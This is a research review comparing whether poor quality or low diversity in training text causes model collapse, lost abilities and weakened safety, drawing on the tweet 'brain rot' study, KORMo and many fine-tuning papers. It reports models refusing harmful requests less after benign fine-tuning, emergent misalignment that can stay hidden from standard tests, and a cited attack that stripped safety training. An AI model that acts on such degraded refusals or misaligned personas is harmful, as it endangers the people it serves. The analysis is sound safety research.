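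| Property of the human text | All chains | Tweets | Reddit (Webis) | Reddit submissions | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | −0.0603 | −0.004, −0.028 | −0.089, −0.048 | 0.008, 0.011 | −0.024, −0.072 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.0105 | 0.014, 0.032 | 0.041, 0.019 | 0.013, 0.006 | −0.018, 0.022 |
| Quality | 0.0616 | −0.004, 0.055 | 0.034, −0.002 | 0.011, 0.006 | 0.030, 0.102 |
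| Text length | −0.1327 | 0.016, −0.055 | −0.103, 0.004 | −0.024, −0.018 | −0.041, −0.122 |

A positive coefficient means that chains retained more quality when the human text had more of the property. Across all chains, quality fell less when the human text was better or more semantically varied, and fell more when it was longer or had a more varied vocabulary.

The coefficients can't be in raw units. The researchers measured length in characters, and at −0.1327 per character, eight extra characters would eliminate all of a chain's quality. They must have put the properties on a common scale, most likely standard deviations. If so, and if the outcome is still a plain ratio, a chain kept about 6 percentage points less of its starting quality when the human text was one standard deviation above average in lexical diversity, and about 6 points more when the text was one standard deviation above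 average in quality. Semantic diversity had about a sixth as large an effect.

This evidence only modestly supports the diversity account. Low semantic diversity predicted a steeper decline, but quality was a stronger predictor, and low *lexical* diversity predicted a gentler decline.

### Why the two kinds of diversity point in opposite directions

Text on many subjects needs many words, so the two kinds of diversity tend to rise together. A regression that includes only one of them partly picks up the effect of the other. Suppose their correlation across clusters is $\rho$, and ignore the other four properties. With the coefficients for all chains, semantic diversity on its own would then get a coefficient of

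$$0.0105-0.0603\,\rho,$$

which is negative once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.17. A study that measured only semantic diversity could therefore conclude that it does harm.

Kovač and colleagues found that semantic diversity alone was associated with larger losses on the Webis Reddit posts, though the association was statistically significant in only one case. When they added vocabulary size to the regression, semantic diversity was associated with smaller losses and vocabulary size with larger ones. They recommend adding new meanings to a corpus without enlarging its vocabulary unnecessarily.

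The quality rating may partly explain why extra words do harm. The prompt described text with a score of 0 as meaningless and "broken-off or repetitive", and text with a score of 100 as having advanced vocabulary, so a rich vocabulary that makes a text better counts partly as quality. The regression compares clusters with the same quality rating, where the extra words may be mostly misspellings, usernames and slang. Small models probably reproduce such strings badly, and rare strings are also the first to disappear in sampling. If so, the negative coefficient mainly reflects noise, and more varied good prose needn't do harm.

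The overlap also means that the regression separates quality from diversity less cleanly than the table suggests. Repetition lowers the quality score, so some of the benefit that the regression attributes to quality could come from lexical diversity. Human ratings do little to resolve this, since the judge's scores correlated at only about 0.52 with people's ratings of a set of stories.

### Why the estimates are weaker than an experiment

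Some coefficients change sign between collections. Lexical diversity's is positive in both regressions on Reddit submissions, and semantic diversity's is negative in a regression on Wikipedia. Kovač and colleagues point out that several of the properties, including both kinds of diversity, had the same sign wherever they were significant, so these reversals may be due to chance. Lexical diversity was the most reliable predictor, significant in 11 of 18 regressions (nine for each outcome), compared with seven for quality and five for semantic diversity.

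The tweets are closest to the text in the "brain rot" experiment. When a quarter of the text was synthetic, the tweets followed the overall pattern, and quality had a larger coefficient than semantic diversity. When an eighth was synthetic, the coefficients for quality and lexical diversity were almost zero.

Combining the collections can also create or hide effects. When the outcome was retained *diversity*, the coefficient for semantic diversity was positive in all eight regressions on single collections, from 0.0003 to 0.0291. In the regression on all the chains together, it was −0.0007. Wikipedia paragraphs differ from tweets in many ways, and those differences can bias the combined regression's estimates of the six properties' effects. The same problem might explain why the combined coefficient for length is larger than any of the separate ones.

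Even within one collection, the researchers did not choose how diverse each cluster was. A Reddit cluster with an unusual vocabulary might be about chemistry or a video game, and small models may struggle with those subjects for other reasons. The clusters from the Webis posts also aren't independent. The researchers grouped the same posts in 120 ways and sampled 200 of the 1,088 resulting clusters, so one post can appear in several. This overlap probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

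A more direct test in the same paper used human text selected to differ in quality. Better text led to better output after 20 generations in every collection. But this may only be because the chains started from a higher level, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they also declined more slowly. For Reddit, the decline was slower with better text according to a figure caption, but there was no strong difference according to the discussion. Quality had no clear effect on how much diversity survived, except in a set of tweets by US senators, where chains trained on low-quality text seemed to lose more.

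### Korean text from a single generator

*KORMo* (2025) attributes the loss of abilities in a much larger model to low diversity. The Korean-English model has 10.8 billion parameters, and other language models wrote about two-thirds of its Korean training text. The first stage of training used about a trillion tokens, mostly from ordinary web pages. The second used 1.8 trillion tokens of better web text, synthetic text and simple reasoning problems.

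The developers ran the second stage twice, and one run failed. All the synthetic Korean text in the failed run came from one dataset written by the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, while the successful run used text from several generators and several kinds of source material. During the failed run, average scores on English tests swung between 0.55 and 0.63, and Korean scores fell to about where they had been early in the first stage. The developers call this model collapse and blame the single generator and the narrow range of source texts and prompts.

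This is closer to the junk experiments, since further training damaged a model that already worked. It differs from collapse in the usual sense because KORMo never trained on its own output. Low diversity is a plausible cause. One generator with one kind of prompt may produce many documents with much the same content, and training a strong model on these may be almost like training it on copies.

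But the developers did not match the two sets of synthetic text for quality. According to their list of sources, more than half of the synthetic Korean text in the full mixture came from models with 120 billion or 235 billion parameters. The failed run used only a 30-billion-parameter generator, so its text may have been lower in quality as well as less diverse. The full mixture also included Korean reasoning examples, which the failed run lacked.

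The amount of text is another problem. The single dataset holds about 33 billion tokens, while the full mixture has about 97 billion tokens of synthetic Korean. Unless the developers generated more text, the failed run either went through each document about three times or had much less Korean overall. Muennighoff and colleagues found that three passes usually do almost no harm, but a smaller share of Korean could well have lowered the Korean scores.

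The loss in English is the hardest part to explain. About 94% of the tokens in the second stage were English, and the developers did not change them. A lack of variety in the other 6% seems unlikely to have caused so much damage on its own. The large swings in the scores suggest that training had become unstable, and we can't tell from a single failed run whether the Korean text was responsible.

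Another experiment by the same developers is evidence against blaming the use of a single generator. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens of synthetic English, which they list as the work of one model, Mistral-Nemo-12B. The trained model averaged 45.7 on their tests, compared with 44.5 for the same model trained on filtered web pages. Text from one generator is therefore not always harmful, at least when its source pages are good and probably varied.

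### Sixteen small models or one

A single model's errors and omissions might matter less if the next round of training also drew on other models. Hodel and West (2025) tested this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They randomly divided the same Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its share and wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled the output, divided it equally again, and repeated this for ten rounds. They scored the models by perplexity on real Wikipedia text.

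The single model did best at first because it had the most text to learn from, but it quickly got worse. The group of four did best on average over all ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly and improved over the rounds. The advantage of having more models grew when Hodel and West used a larger model or more text, and it remained when they added 10% real text in every round.

The experiment divided the text at random, so quality was equal at the start, but quality could vary after that. Perplexity on real text rises if the training text becomes lower in quality and also if it becomes less diverse, so the scores don't show whether the extra models prevented a loss of quality or a loss of diversity.

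The amount of training may also explain part of the result. With 16 models, each one trains on a sixteenth of the text in every round and takes about a sixteenth as many training steps, so it moves away from its original state more slowly, whether or not the other models correct its errors. The group of 16 improved slowly, as one would expect of models still learning to write like Wikipedia. Varying the number of models is also only an indirect test of how varied a training corpus should be.

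### Changes in output and loss of ability

Most of these studies measure the text that models write, or how well those models predict human text. The junk experiments measure whether a model can still solve problems. A model can do badly on one kind of measure and well on the other. For example, it might write repetitive posts and still answer science questions correctly.

Kovač and colleagues found evidence suggesting that damage to output can stay within one kind of text. They trained models on Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter text together, using a separate instruction to request each kind. They then checked whether the properties of one kind, such as the tweets, predicted changes in another, such as the Wikipedia paragraphs. Only three of the 21 significant effects crossed from one kind of text to another. They tested 72 such cross-effects, so chance alone would produce three or four at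 the usual 5% threshold.

In the "brain rot" experiment, by contrast, training on tweets lowered scores on science questions. The two results are compatible. The models in the mixed chains kept training on all three kinds of text, and the separate instructions may have helped keep them apart, like the special token in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. Xing and colleagues trained their models on tweets alone until the final instruction tuning. If that difference matters, mixing in other text should protect a model's abilities even when the tweets are bad and repetitive.

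*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, by Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, is closest in method to the junk experiments. The researchers continued to pretrain the open OLMo-2 models on text the models had written, over several rounds, and measured both perplexity and task performance. The simplest version of this training improved neither. This lack of improvement is a weaker result than the collapse of the small Wikipedia models, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the generated text's quality from that of its diversity.

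There is even less evidence on safety. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) studies whether training on synthetic biographies strengthens social biases. Kovač and colleagues tracked political opinion in chains that started from the senators' tweets. Over the generations, strongly left-wing and right-wing tweets became rarer and neutral ones more common, much as rare documents disappear in the copying example. They didn't test whether the models would still refuse harmful requests.

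## Does the loss of safety follow quality, diversity or something else?

After training on tweets, Llama 3 8B complied more readily with harmful requests, even when GPT-4o-mini had labelled the tweets high-quality. Xing and colleagues count this loss of safety among the symptoms of "brain rot". But their comparisons link it more closely to short posts than to low-quality ones, and the corpus with the most duplication, of those they checked, did comparatively little damage.

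### How the study scored safety

The researchers gave each model harmful requests from two collections. AdvBench consists of direct instructions to do something harmful. HH-RLHF is a larger collection of conversations, and they used only people's attempts to provoke a model into a harmful reply. GPT-4o rated the risk of each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings so that the worst possible average is 100.

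Almost all the published scores are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if the researchers averaged the ratings over 100 prompts and multiplied by 20. If so, a model that refused every prompt would score 20, and the choice of prompts alone would give the gap between two models a standard error of up to about 6 points.

These are the risks for Llama 3 8B, grouped by the length of the training documents (a dash marks a score the paper doesn't give):

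| Training text | Length | AdvBench risk | HH-RLHF risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 61.4 | 57.2 |
| Long posts, any popularity | Over 100 tokens | 61.2 | – |
| Long posts, zero popularity (M1 control) | Over 100 tokens | 68.0 | 63.4 |
| C4 web pages | Web pages | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| Posts with zero popularity | Mixed | 64.8 | – |
| Posts with popularity over 500 | Mixed | 71.2 | – |
| Random posts | Mixed | 83.1 | 67.8 |
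| Posts labelled high-quality (M2 control) | Mixed | 83.8 | 61.8 |
| Posts labelled junk (M2 junk) | Mixed | 84.4 | 70.2 |
| Short posts, popularity over 500 (M1 junk) | Under 30 tokens | 88.8 | 70.8 |
| Short posts, any popularity | Under 30 tokens | 89.8 | – |

The baseline's score of 61.4 may already include some damage from the Alpaca instruction tuning.

### Short posts did more damage than bad ones

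On AdvBench, selecting posts by length alone produced a gap in risk of 28.6 points, compared with 6.4 for popularity alone and 0.6 for the quality label. High-quality posts raised the risk by 22.4 points over the baseline, and junk posts raised it by 23.0. Keeping only the posts that GPT-4o-mini labeled high-quality would therefore have led to almost the same loss of safety as keeping only the junk.

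Length may explain why the posts approved as high-quality did so much harm. Long posts are rare, so most of these were probably much shorter than the posts in the M1 control.

On HH-RLHF, by contrast, the quality label produced a gap of 8.4 points, slightly more than the 7.4 points between M1 junk and its control. Neither gap is much larger than its probable standard error, so quality may have an effect on these prompts, but this is uncertain.

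Length also can't explain the differences among the corpora of mixed length. Popular posts are about as long as the average post, and posts with zero popularity are about 9% shorter. Models trained on these two corpora had AdvBench risks of 71.2 and 64.8, while training on random posts of about the same average length led to a risk of 83.1. Either posts of middling popularity are especially harmful, which seems unlikely, or scores vary a lot from one training run to the next.

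Low diversity is a worse explanation. The researchers found near-copies in 20.6% of the M1 control and 5.7% of the M1 junk, yet the model trained on the much more repetitive control was much safer. The mixtures of M2 junk and control also count against this explanation. They were more varied than either pure corpus, but the models trained on mixtures with 50% and 80% junk had risks of 89.6 and 89.8, higher than the models trained on either corpus alone.

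The other three models show how unstable these results are. Each number is the risk after junk minus the risk after control:

| Model | AdvBench, M1 | AdvBench, M2 | HH-RLHF, M1 | HH-RLHF, M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8 | 0.6 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 5.6 | 10.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.4 | −7.6 | 2.8 | −2.6 |
| Average | 11.6 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 3.5 |

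In every case, M1 junk left the model less safe than its control did, though the AdvBench gap for Qwen2.5 7B was negligible. Qwen3 4B was safer on both tests after training on the low-quality posts than on the high-quality ones. Qwen2.5 7B had a higher AdvBench risk after a corpus with 80% M1 junk (61.0) than after pure M1 junk (44.4), which is hard to explain except by chance. The average M2 gap on AdvBench is close to zero, so the study offers almost no evidence that the quality label predicts this kind of harm.

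### Why harmless text can weaken refusals

Researchers knew before the tweet experiment that training on harmless data can make a model less safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary, useful examples for one epoch, and both became less safe. Poorly chosen training settings could also cause unintended safety failures.

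Models that stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning still seem to represent which requests are harmful, so the damage lies mostly in how they respond. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. Even when the models had stopped refusing, a simple classifier could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' internal activations.

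Some harmless data damages a model's safety far more than other harmless data. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) used a model's internal representations and gradients to pick out the most damaging harmless examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on them raised the success rate of harmful requests from under 20% to over 70%, more than an openly harmful dataset of the same size did. Other studies have linked the damage to outlying examples, to instruction-style data, and to similarity between the new data and the original safety data. None of these properties is the same as low quality or low diversity.

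Forgetting is a likely cause of the loss of safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned three models on mathematics, sentiment classification and code, using methods designed to stop a model from losing old abilities. These methods preserved safety, and the best of them trained the model again on stored material from earlier training. Protecting old behaviour would probably help less if the content of the new text caused the harm.

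This would explain why both M2 corpora raised the risk. Both probably contained few examples of an assistant refusing a request, so training on either could weaken that behaviour. It may also explain why short posts were worse, since the M1 junk model may have received many more weight updates than its control, and more updates could weaken refusals further.

Another possibility is that short posts mostly retrain how a text begins. A reply that opens with "I can't help with that" will usually remain a refusal, so the first few tokens strongly affect whether a model refuses. The first ten tokens of each post make up at least a third of the M1 junk and less than a tenth of the M1 control. This is a conjecture, and the published comparisons can't separate it from an effect of the number of updates.

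Forgetting also casts doubt on the claim that the damage is deeply internalized. After the best attempt at repair, the AdvBench risk was still 17.4 points above the baseline, but the researchers didn't choose any of the repair text to teach refusals. A few hundred examples of safe replies might have worked much better.

### Variety in the safety training

Diversity does seem to matter for refusals in one respect, the variety of the examples from which a model first learned to refuse. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of safe replies, which ranged in variety from one fixed template to many styles. They then trained the models on unsafe replies or on Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to safety.

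Models trained on more varied safe replies became safer and lost that safety more slowly, even when further trained on Alpaca. The researchers compared the rate of loss at equal levels of safety, so the higher starting point doesn't explain the slower loss. They repeated each run three times.

Their theory describes a "rebound force" that pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour. In the simplest case, the force at a given position in the reply is

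$$F=-p\sum_i a_i^2+(1-p)\sum_i b_i^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the finished reply will be safe, $a_i$ is the probability of token $i$ coming next in a safe reply, and $b_i$ is the same for an unsafe one. A negative value pulls the model away from safety. If $p$ is close to 1 and every safe reply continues with the same token, the force is about −1. With ten equally likely continuations, each $a_i$ is 0.1 and the force is about −0.1. A model that has learned only one way to refuse is therefore easier to push back.

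Huang and colleagues didn't measure these forces in the language models, and they treat the experiments only as consistent with the theory. The four sets may also have differed in quality, since a canned refusal is usually less helpful than one written for the request. Still, this result could help explain why the same tweets damaged some models so much more than others.

It is less clear whether variety in the *later* data protects refusals. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 attack that removed safety training by overfitting the model to just ten harmless examples. That supports the diversity account, but with far more repetition than in the tweet experiment, which made three passes over thousands of posts.

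A comparison at more ordinary levels gave mixed results. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on either human-written or model-written answers to the same questions. The human answers were more varied in wording, scoring 89.2 out of 100 on a measure based on Self-BLEU, while the synthetic ones scored 79.6. Fine-tuning on the human answers still caused a strong breakdown of safety.

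The human answers were also about a third as long, which by itself can raise this kind of diversity score, and much less familiar to the models. Llama 3.1 8B had a median perplexity of 7.0 on them, compared with 2.6 on answers by other small models and 1.3 on its own answers. Their shorter length and unfamiliarity could each help explain the greater damage.

Schaffelder and Gatt also compared training on synthetic answers from a single model with training on answers from several. They counted how many replies to jailbreak prompts were both harmful and well written. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, training on answers from one small model was especially risky, and using several small models seemed to help. With larger source models, the share of dangerous replies was instead higher for mixed sources. They caution that mixing sources also mixes styles and safety standards, so the comparison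 doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

The evidence on refusals favours forgetting over low quality or low diversity as the explanation. How much a model forgets seems to depend on the length and style of the new text, the training settings and how well the model had learned to refuse. Low diversity in the junk posts is a poor explanation because the safest of the M1 models was trained on the more repetitive corpus.

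### Narrow bad advice and broad misbehaviour

Quality matters much more for a different kind of failure, *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on harmful answers in one narrow area gives malicious or unethical answers to ordinary questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the problem mostly affects answers to harmless questions and has little effect on answers to harmful ones. AdvBench would therefore be a poor test for it.

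Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the resulting models on 44 unrelated prompts. The wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every subject, and the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The three sets in each subject used the same questions, so a difference in topics can't explain the result.

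In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), nearly all the matched controls also produced little or no misalignment. The exception was Ministral-3-14B trained on *secure* code, which scored 0.275, while no other control scored above 0.090.

The result is less clear-cut for human-written text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) took chemistry questions from a public forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. The better of the two M2 corpora also did some harm.

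Betley and colleagues also varied how many different examples of insecure code the model saw, while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Models trained on 500 examples, repeated many times, became less misaligned than models trained on all 6,000. More varied harmful data spread the misbehaviour further, which is the opposite of what the diversity account predicts. This fits the experiments on artificial facts, in which models applied what they had learned more widely after seeing it in more contexts.

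*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) provides some evidence the other way. It trained models on 13 categories of harmful examples and found that categories whose examples were more alike made models unsafe more readily. Malware had the highest average similarity, at 0.795, and economic harm was among the lowest, at 0.627. But this is a correlation across 13 categories that also differ in many other ways, so the test with a fixed number of steps is better evidence.

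Harmful data can have a broad effect without covering a wide range of subjects. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made 12 equal-sized datasets by combining three subjects with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Misalignment spread readily from one subject to the others, but less readily between tasks.

The choice and format of examples also matter. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selection of 5% of the harmful examples produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another of the same size produced only 20%. A study that trains on a small subset could mistake the effect of an unusual selection for that of low variety. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues kept the content of harmful examples but changed their format, for example by rewriting medical advice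 as computer code, which cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also found that models misbehaved most on prompts whose internal representations were close to those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary prompts, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the prompt contained elements of the coding data, misalignment reappeared and rose with the share of insecure code. Adding varied, harmless text to junk training data may therefore hide a problem from standard tests without removing it.

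Most tweets are not answers to questions, let alone harmful answers, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to tweets. But raw text can have similar effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added 500 million tokens of synthetic text about how AI systems behave, and found that the text's content changed how often models gave misaligned answers. In base models, the effect was larger when the text came late in pretraining.

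### Personality scores and the tone of the posts

The tweet study's personality results could be a mild form of the same thing, with the model picking up the character of the posts. The study used TRAIT, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks what it would do in a given situation. Its makers expanded items from human personality questionnaires into about 1,600 descriptions, and had GPT-4 write five scenarios for each. The test covers the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness and openness, and three undesirable ones: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people). A score describes the model's choices in these scenarios, and doesn't imply that it has a personality in the human sense.

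These are four of the scores for Llama 3 8B:

| Trait | Baseline | M1 junk | M1 control | M2 junk | M2 control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 75.7 | 39.7 | 46.1 | 25.8 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 47.0 | 21.9 | 20.9 | 24.2 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 33.0 | 23.7 | 26.1 | 28.5 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 64.3 | 75.3 | 82.0 | 70.6 |

M1 junk made all four scores worse than its control did. M2 junk worsened only psychopathy, and the other three scores were better after junk than after high-quality posts. About half of the rise in psychopathy under M1 also occurred with the control posts, so that half isn't specific to junk.

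The large rise in psychopathy also occurred only in Llama. After M1 junk, none of the three Qwen models scored above 12.2, and Qwen3 4B fell from 21.5 to 2.1. Agreeableness was lower after M1 junk than after the control in all four models, but outside Llama the difference was less than 3 points.

To look for an explanation in the tone of the posts, Xing and colleagues ran automatic classifiers on 5,000 posts from each corpus. The M1 junk scored three times as high as its control for negative sentiment (0.175 against 0.058), about five times as high for anger (0.016 against 0.003), and four times as high for use of words like "I" and "me" (0.012 against 0.003). It also scored higher for insults and toxicity. All these differences are in the direction one would expect if the model imitated the posts.

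The M2 corpora allow a rough check. The model trained on the M2 control had worse scores for narcissism, Machiavellianism and agreeableness than the model trained on M2 junk. Anger, toxicity and self-reference don't fit this result, since M2 junk also had more of all three than its control. Negative sentiment fits better, as it was higher in the control (0.254 against 0.199), mainly because of long political commentary.

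Negative sentiment can't be the whole explanation either. The M2 control was more negative than the M1 junk, yet the model trained on it scored 24.2 for narcissism, compared with 47.0 for the model trained on the junk. The researchers call these features potential mediators and don't claim to have shown that they cause the changes. A corpus of angry but well-argued posts could have the same effect as angry junk, in which case the cause would be neither low quality nor low diversity.

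Other text can shift these scores too. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) further trained Llama 3 8B on equal amounts of text from different parts of a large corpus, including academic, legal and literary writing, to produce models with different personality profiles. A shift in personality therefore does not by itself show that the training text was bad.

Tone is therefore the most plausible cause of the personality changes under M1, though the evidence for it is weak. The published scores offer little support for low diversity as the cause, since the M1 control data contained far more copies but training on it led to milder scores. But the researchers didn't report personality scores for the models trained on short posts, popular posts, random posts or web pages, so even the effect of length on these scores is unknown.

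## Study designs that could separate the two causes

To separate the effects of low quality and low diversity, an experiment needs to compare good and bad text that are equally diverse, at both high and low diversity. Researchers have run parts of such an experiment, mostly in fine-tuning and computer vision.

### Why an equal token budget is not enough

Training runs with equal token budgets can still differ in the number of documents, copies, subjects and weight updates, and in the quality and diversity of their text. Quality is fairly easy to control because each document has its own score. A researcher can pair every junk post with a better post of the same length and subject, and can replace one pair without affecting the others. Pairing doesn't control diversity. Suppose a junk corpus has 1,000 different posts about football, and the researcher looks for the closest good post to each.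 If the same good post is the closest every time, all 1,000 pairs match well, but the control corpus is one post repeated 1,000 times. Researchers therefore have to score diversity on the whole corpus and recompute the score after every change.

Selecting for quality usually changes diversity too. *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that choosing examples by quality alone produced a less varied set. *H-MSAE* (2026) compared selections of 50,000 conversations each. The random selection was fairly varied but had lower average quality, while an existing selection method picked better conversations that were more alike. Comparing filtered text with an equal number of random examples therefore doesn't isolate the effect of quality.

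### Crossing quality with diversity

The most direct design is a two-by-two factorial with four corpora: high-quality and varied, high-quality and repetitive, low-quality and varied, and low-quality and repetitive. It shows the effect of quality at each level of diversity, the effect of diversity at each level of quality, and whether the two interact. The design fails if the corpora also differ in some third way. For example, if the repetitive high-quality text is all about science, it may raise scores on a science test for that reason alone.

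*LIMA* (2023) tested three of the four combinations of quality and diversity by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on three datasets of 2,000 examples each. Filtered answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were good and varied. Unfiltered answers from the same sites were varied but worse. Articles from wikiHow were good, but every question was a "how to" question. ChatGPT rated the resulting models' helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers averaged 0.5 points more than the one trained on unfiltered answers, and it also scored higher than the wikiHow model. The experiment didn't include poor, uniform text, so it can't show whether the effect of quality depends on diversity. The paper also acknowledges that Stack Exchange and wikiHow may differ in other ways.

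*DNN No-Reference PSTN Speech Quality Prediction* (2020) used a full factorial design to train a model that predicts how people would rate the sound of telephone recordings. The starting set had 2,500 recordings with four human ratings each. The study doubled the number of recordings, the number of ratings per recording, or both, and trained the model six times on each set. Both changes helped. Adding recordings, which increased variety, seemed to help more than adding ratings, which made the ratings more accurate, but it also doubled the amount of training material.

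*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) is the closest experiment on reasoning in language models. The researchers generated mathematics problems and fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 problems. They selected each subset at random, for quality, for diversity (the number of different skills needed), or for both. Selecting for both worked best at nearly every size. Quality helped more than diversity on problems like those in the training data. Diversity helped more on problems from a harder competition, where the share solved at least once in 96 attempts rose from 19% with random selection to 25%.

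That experiment defined quality as difficulty, measured by how often the model failed to solve a problem. Harder problems were also more likely to have faulty intended solutions, so a rater who scored accuracy might have reversed the quality labels. The random subset was average in both quality and diversity, so the experiment had no set that was low in both.

Two other comparisons have the same gap. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that training on 1,000 worked solutions chosen for quality, difficulty and diversity produced a much better model than training on 1,000 picked at random. But the randomly picked solutions also came from a high-quality pool. The 2024 survey by Havrilla and colleagues cites work on reasoning in which models scaled better with more diverse data than with higher-quality data that was no more diverse.

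Computer vision has similar results. In *You Don't Have to Be Perfect to Be Amazing* (2023), a study of synthetic medical images, realistic images with little variety still improved accuracy on the original task, but they didn't teach features useful for other tasks, whereas less realistic images could. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) separated the variety of synthetic images from the distance between their average and the average of real images. Variety had the larger effect on accuracy, although too much of it made some images wrong. Because distance from the real average isn't quite the same as low quality, this study only approximates a comparison of diversity and quality.

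Large factorial experiments are feasible in pretraining, at least with small models. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models on every combination of seven amounts of distinct Arabic text and five values for each of two training settings, for a total of 175 runs. The amount of distinct text, together with its interaction with one setting, accounted for 96% of the variation in loss. That share depends on the ranges tested, because a factor looks more important when it is tested over a wider range. The experiment didn't vary quality, and it covered only some of the combinations for larger models.

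None of these experiments continued the pretraining of a finished model on junk and measured what it lost.

### Subsampling to equal diversity

A researcher can also start with real junk and control corpora and select a subset of each so that the two subsets have the same diversity score. Any gap in test scores between models trained on them would then come from quality or from something else the diversity score doesn't measure. Random subsets usually won't work, because large random samples from one corpus all have about the same diversity score. The researcher has to select posts deliberately, for example from fewer subjects, and then check that the selection hasn't changed their average quality.

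In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) generated 1.5 million problems for each of two tasks, using one model and one procedure to keep quality roughly constant. They then drew 300 subsets of fixed sizes but different levels of diversity, and fine-tuned a model on each. For mathematics, with 100,000 problems per subset, diversity measured by a Vendi score computed from embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance on unfamiliar tests. The correlation was 0.90 for G-Vendi, a Vendi score computed from gradients.

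Using one procedure may not have kept quality constant. The average perplexity of a subset's problems also correlated with performance, at −0.63. That average is calculated by scoring each document separately, so the subsets differed in more than diversity.

The same paper shows how matching on the wrong score could mislead. Jung and colleagues built one set of problems from 10,000 example problems and 100 invented personas, and another from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. The first had more kinds of reasoning, the second more topics and phrasings. With 10,000 problems from each set, the results were:

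| Set | Performance on unfamiliar tests | Vendi score, embeddings | Vendi score, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many example problems, few personas | 54.8 | 22.0 | 63.2 |
| Few example problems, many personas | 38.2 | 24.5 | 51.9 |

Someone who matched on embeddings would have called the sets about equally diverse and might have blamed the 17-point gap on quality.

Another approach is to remove the extreme cases. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) used this to separate two correlated measures of training examples, alignment and response ratio. The researchers removed the examples with the highest alignment, regrouped the rest by response ratio, and trained again. The relation between response ratio and performance barely changed, which suggests that alignment wasn't responsible for it. A junk study could similarly remove the most formulaic posts from both corpora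 and check whether the gap remains.

### Adding copies to good text

A researcher can instead make the control corpus as redundant as the junk. Suppose 30% of the junk posts are surplus copies, and the control has 12,000 different posts. The researcher keeps 8,400 of them at random and replaces the rest with 3,600 copies of those kept. The number of posts stays the same, and the token count and average quality change only by chance. If the scores then fall as far as they did with junk, that amount of copying is enough to cause the damage without bad text. If the scores don't fall, copying alone can't explain the damage, although it might still do harm when combined with bad text.

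The copies in the control should be as concentrated on a few posts as those in the junk. Even then, repeating posts isn't quite the same as including thousands of jokes with the same structure. In the engagement version of the tweet experiment, the control already had more copies than the junk, so the better test would limit the control to as few subjects and authors as the junk has.

Testing several doses is better than testing one, particularly because the harm from repetition can peak at an intermediate level. Xing and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of junk into good text, which varied the dose of junk but changed quality and diversity together. Models given a dose of zero need the same training as the others. In its experiments on synthetic text, *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) included a chain of models trained on the same amount of purely human text with the same procedure,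 to separate the effect of synthetic text from that of repeated training.

### Rewriting the same content

Rewriting a document can change its quality without changing its subject. The closest published example, Velasco and Roque's *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), changed difficulty instead of quality. It used Llama 3.1 8B to simplify 2 billion tokens of educational web text, one paragraph at a time, then trained models with 28 million to 500 million parameters on either the original or the simplified text.

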